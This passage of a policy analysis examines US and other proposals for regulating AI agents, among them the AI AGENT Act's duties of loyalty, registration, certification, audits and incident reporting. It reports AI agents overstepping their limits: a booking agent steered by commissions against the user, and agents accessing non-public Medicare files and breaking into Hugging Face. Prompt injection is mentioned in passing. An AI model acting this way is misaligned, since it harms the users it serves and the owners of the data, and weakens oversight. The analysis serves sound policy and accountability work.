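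The draft would give users of large online platforms a right to delegate. A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Its users could appoint a "custodial user agent", software they have expressly authorised to act for them within documented limits until they revoke permission. The platform would have to provide an interface through which the agent could shop, post or change settings on the same terms as the user.

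Platforms could charge for heavy traffic in proportion to what it costs them. They could also refuse an agent that failed their published security standards, but would have to give its provider a reason and 14 days to fix the problem (the June draft still had the 14-day figure in brackets). The provider could appeal to the FTC. A platform with its own agent would have to offer competitors an equivalent interface.

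In return, agents would owe their users several duties:

- **Care.** The agent must act as carefully as an ordinarily prudent person would in a similar position.
- **Loyalty.** It must not benefit at the user's expense, cause her foreseeable harm, or act against her directions or reasonable expectations.
- **Data.** It may use her data only as the delegated service requires, and never for advertising or profiling.
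- **Records.** It must record its actions in real time and show her the records on request, except those she has told it to delete.
- **Sub-delegation.** It may pass her authority to another company's agent only with her express, specific and revocable permission, and the second agent takes on the same duties.

Buying Maya the $840 ticket would breach her directions. The $600 ticket is a harder case because the June wording forbids an agent to act in a way that "will benefit the custodial user agent", and an $80 commission would benefit the software's provider, not the software. A court would probably read the clause to include the provider, but it would be safer for Congress to say so explicitly. Sen. Mark Warner does not intend to ban all commissions. His office's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* mentions affiliate links as a possible source of income, provided that the agent doesn't put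 its own interests ahead of the user's.

Companies could not use contracts or terms of service to avoid these duties, which would answer a common objection to relying on providers' promises. But the duties protect only the user. The FTC would have to accept complaints from users, platforms and, oddly, custodial user agents. The draft does not mention complaints from anyone else, so the procedure would not cover Maya's colleague. Users might also delete records that an outsider needs.

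The FTC would count every affected user as a separate violation when calculating penalties. The maximum penalty per violation of an FTC rule was about $53,000 in 2025, so a provider that earned $80,000 in commissions by steering 1,000 customers could face a penalty of up to $53 million. Courts would rarely impose anything close to the maximum, but counting violations this way makes small harms worth pursuing. However, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out, the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an authenticated agent exceeds its authority, so Maya could win the argument about duty and still not get her $240 back.

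The bill is not law. The U.S. Senate's record lists Warner as its only sponsor and shows that it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

### Registration

Under the draft, a provider would have to register with the FTC before its agent used a platform's interface. The FTC could let providers register by self-attestation, declaring that they meet the requirements. The FTC or a recognised certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration.

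The draft does not clearly require the agent to wait for that evaluation. A provider handling 100,000 bookings a year could complete about 49,000 of them in 180 days with only its own assurances. This may be a sensible compromise for low-risk services, since a new company could start work immediately. The FTC could use its power under the draft to set stricter terms for an agent with access to bank accounts.

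If a provider breaches its duties, the FTC could deregister it. Warner's office writes that only registered agents would be able to access large platforms, while CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reports that the FTC could not bar platforms from using unsuitable providers. The bill's text supports a position in between, since it requires providers to register but only permits platforms to refuse unregistered ones. A platform that admitted a deregistered agent would apparently break no rule, though the agent's provider would.

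Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and deal with the platform as if they were the user. An operator who wants to stay anonymous could avoid registration by using such an agent instead of the official interface.

The draft would burden some people who pose little risk. It counts as a provider anyone who runs an agent only for personal use, so somebody like Summer Yue would have to register before connecting her OpenClaw agent to a large platform. If 10,000 such people registered in one week, the FTC and any certifiers would have to complete nearly 80 evaluations every working day to meet the 180-day limit. An exemption or automatic approval for personal use would make sense, perhaps with a spending limit.

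The FTC's independence is a separate concern. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, notes in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026) that the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* upheld the president's power to dismiss commissioners of independent agencies. A more political FTC might use registration to favour some companies over others. Requiring the FTC to publish its reasons for each decision and allowing companies to appeal to a court would limit this, but both take time, and a small provider may not survive a year without access.

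Goodman also doubts that the technology is ready. The bill calls for reliable records, prompt revocation and good security, and she points out that a model's written reasoning can't yet reliably explain its conduct. She does not think this rules out the bill's approach, because legal requirements can push companies to develop what is missing. The record-keeping duty is also narrower than her criticism suggests. It covers an agent's actions, which ordinary software can log, and does not expressly require the agent's reasons.

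The draft also fails to connect registration to technical standards. It would give NIST 180 days to identify protocols for delegation credentials, revocation and auditable records, but the section on registration doesn't require providers to use them. The FTC could add that requirement in its regulations. Without it, two registered agents might keep records that can't be read with the same tool.

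### Certification, and who pays for it

A certifier tests an agent against a published standard and issues a certificate if it passes. The draft bill would let the FTC recognise independent certifiers whose standards are at least as demanding as the bill's duties and who reassess agents periodically.

A certificate in good standing would create a *rebuttable presumption* of compliance, so in a case against Maya's provider, the FTC would have to produce evidence that the provider had not met its duties. Biometric Update's *US Senator's draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents* notes that this is not a safe harbour, because sufficient evidence would still defeat the presumption. A paired test showing that the commission changed the program's choices should be enough.

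The value of the presumption therefore depends on what the certifier tested. Goodman warns that an agent's honest mistake about a user's preferences may be hard to distinguish from self-preferencing. That is true of a single purchase, but a certifier could tell the two apart fairly often by running paired tests over many purchases, though not by reading the provider's policies alone.

Certificates can also become outdated. If the provider replaces the model or changes its ranking rules after the assessment, the certificate no longer describes the program in use. It would be reasonable to tie each certificate to a version and require a short retest after any change that could affect which offers the program chooses.

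The certifier's income is the hardest part to get right. The draft excludes any certifier that a single provider or platform owns, controls, or supplies with most of its revenue. A certifier could still earn a third of its income from each of three large providers. It could hardly afford to fail any of them, and all three might prefer an easy test.

There is good evidence from pollution auditing that who pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements.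 These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

Judging an agent's loyalty is harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, so a friendly certifier might more easily excuse poor results. The same remedy is still available. Providers could pay a fee to the FTC, which would choose the certifier and have a second one repeat a sample of the tests.

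### Audits after deployment

An auditor examines what an agent has done. For Maya's provider, the evidence would include the action records for a sample of bookings, the commission agreements, and the sellers' and airlines' own records. The AI AGENT Act would require the FTC to assess compliance regularly but does not specify how.

The main risk is box-ticking, because an auditor can confirm that a provider keeps logs, has a complaints policy and employs a responsible officer without learning whether commissions influence bookings. The auditor should choose which bookings to examine without telling the provider in advance, and follow each from the user's instruction to its outcome. The supervisor should also specify which results require action, such as a steering effect above a stated size.

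An audit law can fail if the supervisor does not know who is subject to it. Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent bias audit and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. With a register of agents, the supervisor would at least know who ought to have published a report.

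State laws about advanced AI mostly concern the companies that train the models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May to increase transparency and accountability in the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. These laws may apply to the company that trained the model inside Maya's program, but they do little about a travel company that adds a commission to its ranking rules.

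### Standards and voluntary frameworks

Auditors need standards to audit against, and most current work on standards for agents is voluntary. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, has three parts: guidelines to support industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on security and identity. In October, NIST staff published ten design principles for agent identity, including temporary permissions and logs that an agent cannot alter. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST acknowledges existing standards and technology do not yet satisfy all ten. Companies therefore could not fully comply if supervisors required it now.

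Voluntary guidance can acquire legal force. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* predicts that the guidance will become a de facto standard, and a court might use it to decide what a careful provider would have done. Governments can also require their suppliers to follow it.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would partly do that. It would give NIST a year to publish standards for deploying agents securely. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, these would cover tamper-proof logs and a continuous, machine-readable inventory of all the agents an organisation runs. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. Its supporters include Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products and could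 profit from the requirements. An inventory could still be useful, because a company that can't list its agents can't withdraw their credentials in an emergency.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority concentrates on organisations that deploy agents. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, asks them to do four things:

1. Assess the risks before deployment and limit the agent's tools, data and autonomy accordingly.
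2. Make named people responsible and decide which actions need human approval.
3. Test the agent before release, introduce it gradually and monitor it afterwards.
4. Tell users what the agent can do and train employees who work with it.

If Maya's employer had supplied the program, this framework would have given the employer tasks that the AI AGENT Act leaves mainly to the provider. The employer knows that staff share bookings and could have blocked cancellations from the start. But the framework is voluntary, so an employer that ignored it would face consequences only if it also broke another law.

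| Measure | Status | Whom it mainly addresses | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act | Bill in the Senate | Agent providers and large platforms | Access, duties to users, registration |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Bill in the House | Organisations deploying agents, especially federal contractors | Inventories, verification and logs |
| NIST initiative | Voluntary | Industry and standards bodies | Common guidelines and protocols |
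| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Organisations deploying agents | Risk limits, responsible people, testing, information for users |
| Local Law 144 | Law in New York City | Employers using automated hiring tools | Independent bias audits |
| SB 53 | Law in California | Developers of the most powerful models | Published safety plans and incident reports |
| SB 315 | Passed by Illinois lawmakers in May 2026 | Developers of the largest models | Transparency and accountability |

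### Reporting incidents

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government first heard about it on 10 September, 84 days later.

Although a reporting deadline would not have kept the agent out, it could have given the government time to close the weakness, check whether anyone else had used it and secure the evidence. If the portal kept access logs for only 30 days, for example, the relevant entries would have been deleted 54 days before the notice arrived.

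How much sooner the government would have known depends on when the reporting period begins. The table below compares the 72 hours that European data protection law allows for reporting a personal data breach to a regulator with the 15 days that SB 53 allows for reporting most critical safety incidents. The discovery date of 1 September is invented.

| Deadline | Clock starts at the event, 18 June | Clock starts at discovery, 1 September |
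|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 21 June, 81 days earlier than the actual notice | 4 September, 6 days earlier |
| 15 days | 3 July, 69 days earlier | 16 September, 6 days later |

Under both laws, the deadline runs from discovery, since a company can't report what it doesn't know. A late discovery would therefore have let the company wait even longer than the 84 days under the 15-day deadline. A deadline needs to be paired with a second duty, such as checking within a week every connection that an agent made to an outside system without permission. Otherwise, companies get more time to report if they monitor their agents poorly.

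The existing duties might not have applied to the Medicare case. SB 53 mostly covers incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and opening files need not involve any of these. Data breach laws usually place the main duty on the organisation that holds the data, which may not know that an agent has accessed it. In a case like this, the company running the agent is more likely to know.

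An earlier report might also have warned other organisations. Hugging Face announced the break-in by OpenAI's agents on 16 July, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A report on the Medicare portal by 3 July would have reached a supervisor 13 days earlier. It is unclear whether one report about opened files would have changed anything. Two or three similar reports from different countries might have, but only a shared system would have collected them in one place.

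In *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and Ho argue for a reporting system, drawing on experience in fields such as medicine. Tests before release can't anticipate every problem that appears in real use, and reports let governments learn where rules are needed before writing them. Gailmard and colleagues think the system could start small and grow, without a large new agency.

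The number of incidents a provider reports is a poor measure of safety by itself. A provider that reports five incidents in 10,000 actions has 100 times the incident rate of one that reports 50 in 10 million, even though its total is ten times lower. Incident rates are also misleadingly low for companies that don't look for incidents, because they find fewer to report. Supervisors need to know how many actions each agent took and how the company searched for failures, and they should be careful about publishing rankings of providers.

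The American proposals rely mostly on voluntary reports. Warner's separate Secure AI Development Act would create a public database for them and a way to determine what caused an incident (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *A Framework for America's AI Future*, 2026). *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from the same office, compares the system to aviation safety reporting. But American pilots have a reason to report, because they can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it promptly. An AI company that volunteers a report may get bad publicity and a lawsuit. Limited protection from fines could encourage companies to report near misses, while reporting should be compulsory for serious incidents that affect outsiders.

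The definition of an incident also determines what supervisors learn. In October, NIST and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, handling and reporting failures, mainly while companies train or evaluate agents. Because of an executive order, the agencies now call AI "super intelligence", or SI. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an "SI control incident" requires significant *uninstructed* actions that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards. Unauthorised financial transactions are one example, so an agent that overspent badly enough could qualify.

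Prompt injection does not qualify, because the agencies treat an attacker's planted instructions as instructions. This exclusion makes sense for researchers who study why agents depart from their orders, but it would be a bad basis for a general reporting duty. A person whose medical records have leaked is harmed just as much whether the agent acted by itself or obeyed a malicious email. A general duty to report should depend on the effect, and the report can describe the cause.

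### Supervision and open competition

The cost of supervision does not grow much with a company's size. If registration, certification and audits cost a provider $500,000 a year, that adds $5 to each booking for a company with 100,000 bookings a year and five cents for one with 10 million. Large companies may therefore welcome rules that they publicly call burdensome. Customers would also lose if small providers disappeared, because providers that charge a fee and take no commissions are more likely to be newcomers than established platforms.

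The AI AGENT Act tries to offset this by opening the platforms. Goodman compares it to the *Carterfone* decision of 1968, which made American telephone companies let customers connect other firms' devices to the network. The companies then claimed that these devices could damage the network and required customers to use special protective equipment. In the 1970s, the regulator replaced that requirement with a registration programme, under which any device that met technical standards could connect. In that case, registration helped competition because it took the decision about what could connect away from companies with an interest in refusing.

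Telephones were easier to certify than AI agents because a device that passed an electrical test would behave the same way the next day, while an agent might not. Davis Wright Tremaine also says compulsory access could give attackers more ways into a platform. The bill's public reports of refusals would help the FTC tell real security concerns from excuses to exclude a rival.

Europe's experience suggests that opening platforms to competitors' agents would be slow. The EU's Digital Markets Act already requires dominant platforms to work with competitors' services, and Goodman notes that regulators have found those provisions difficult to enforce against Meta and Apple. A platform can formally comply while offering competitors an interface that is late, unreliable or missing a function that the platform's own agent has.

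Matching the requirements to what an agent can do would protect small providers better than exempting them altogether. An agent that only searches for flights could register with a short form. One that spends up to $600 might need spending controls, logs and an occasional random audit. An agent with access to bank accounts or medical records would need certification even if its provider was small, because a two-person company can leak a patient's records just as a large one can. Public funding for standard tests and open-source logging tools would lower the cost for everyone. It would most help volunteers who maintain agents such as OpenClaw, because they have no customers to pass the cost on to.
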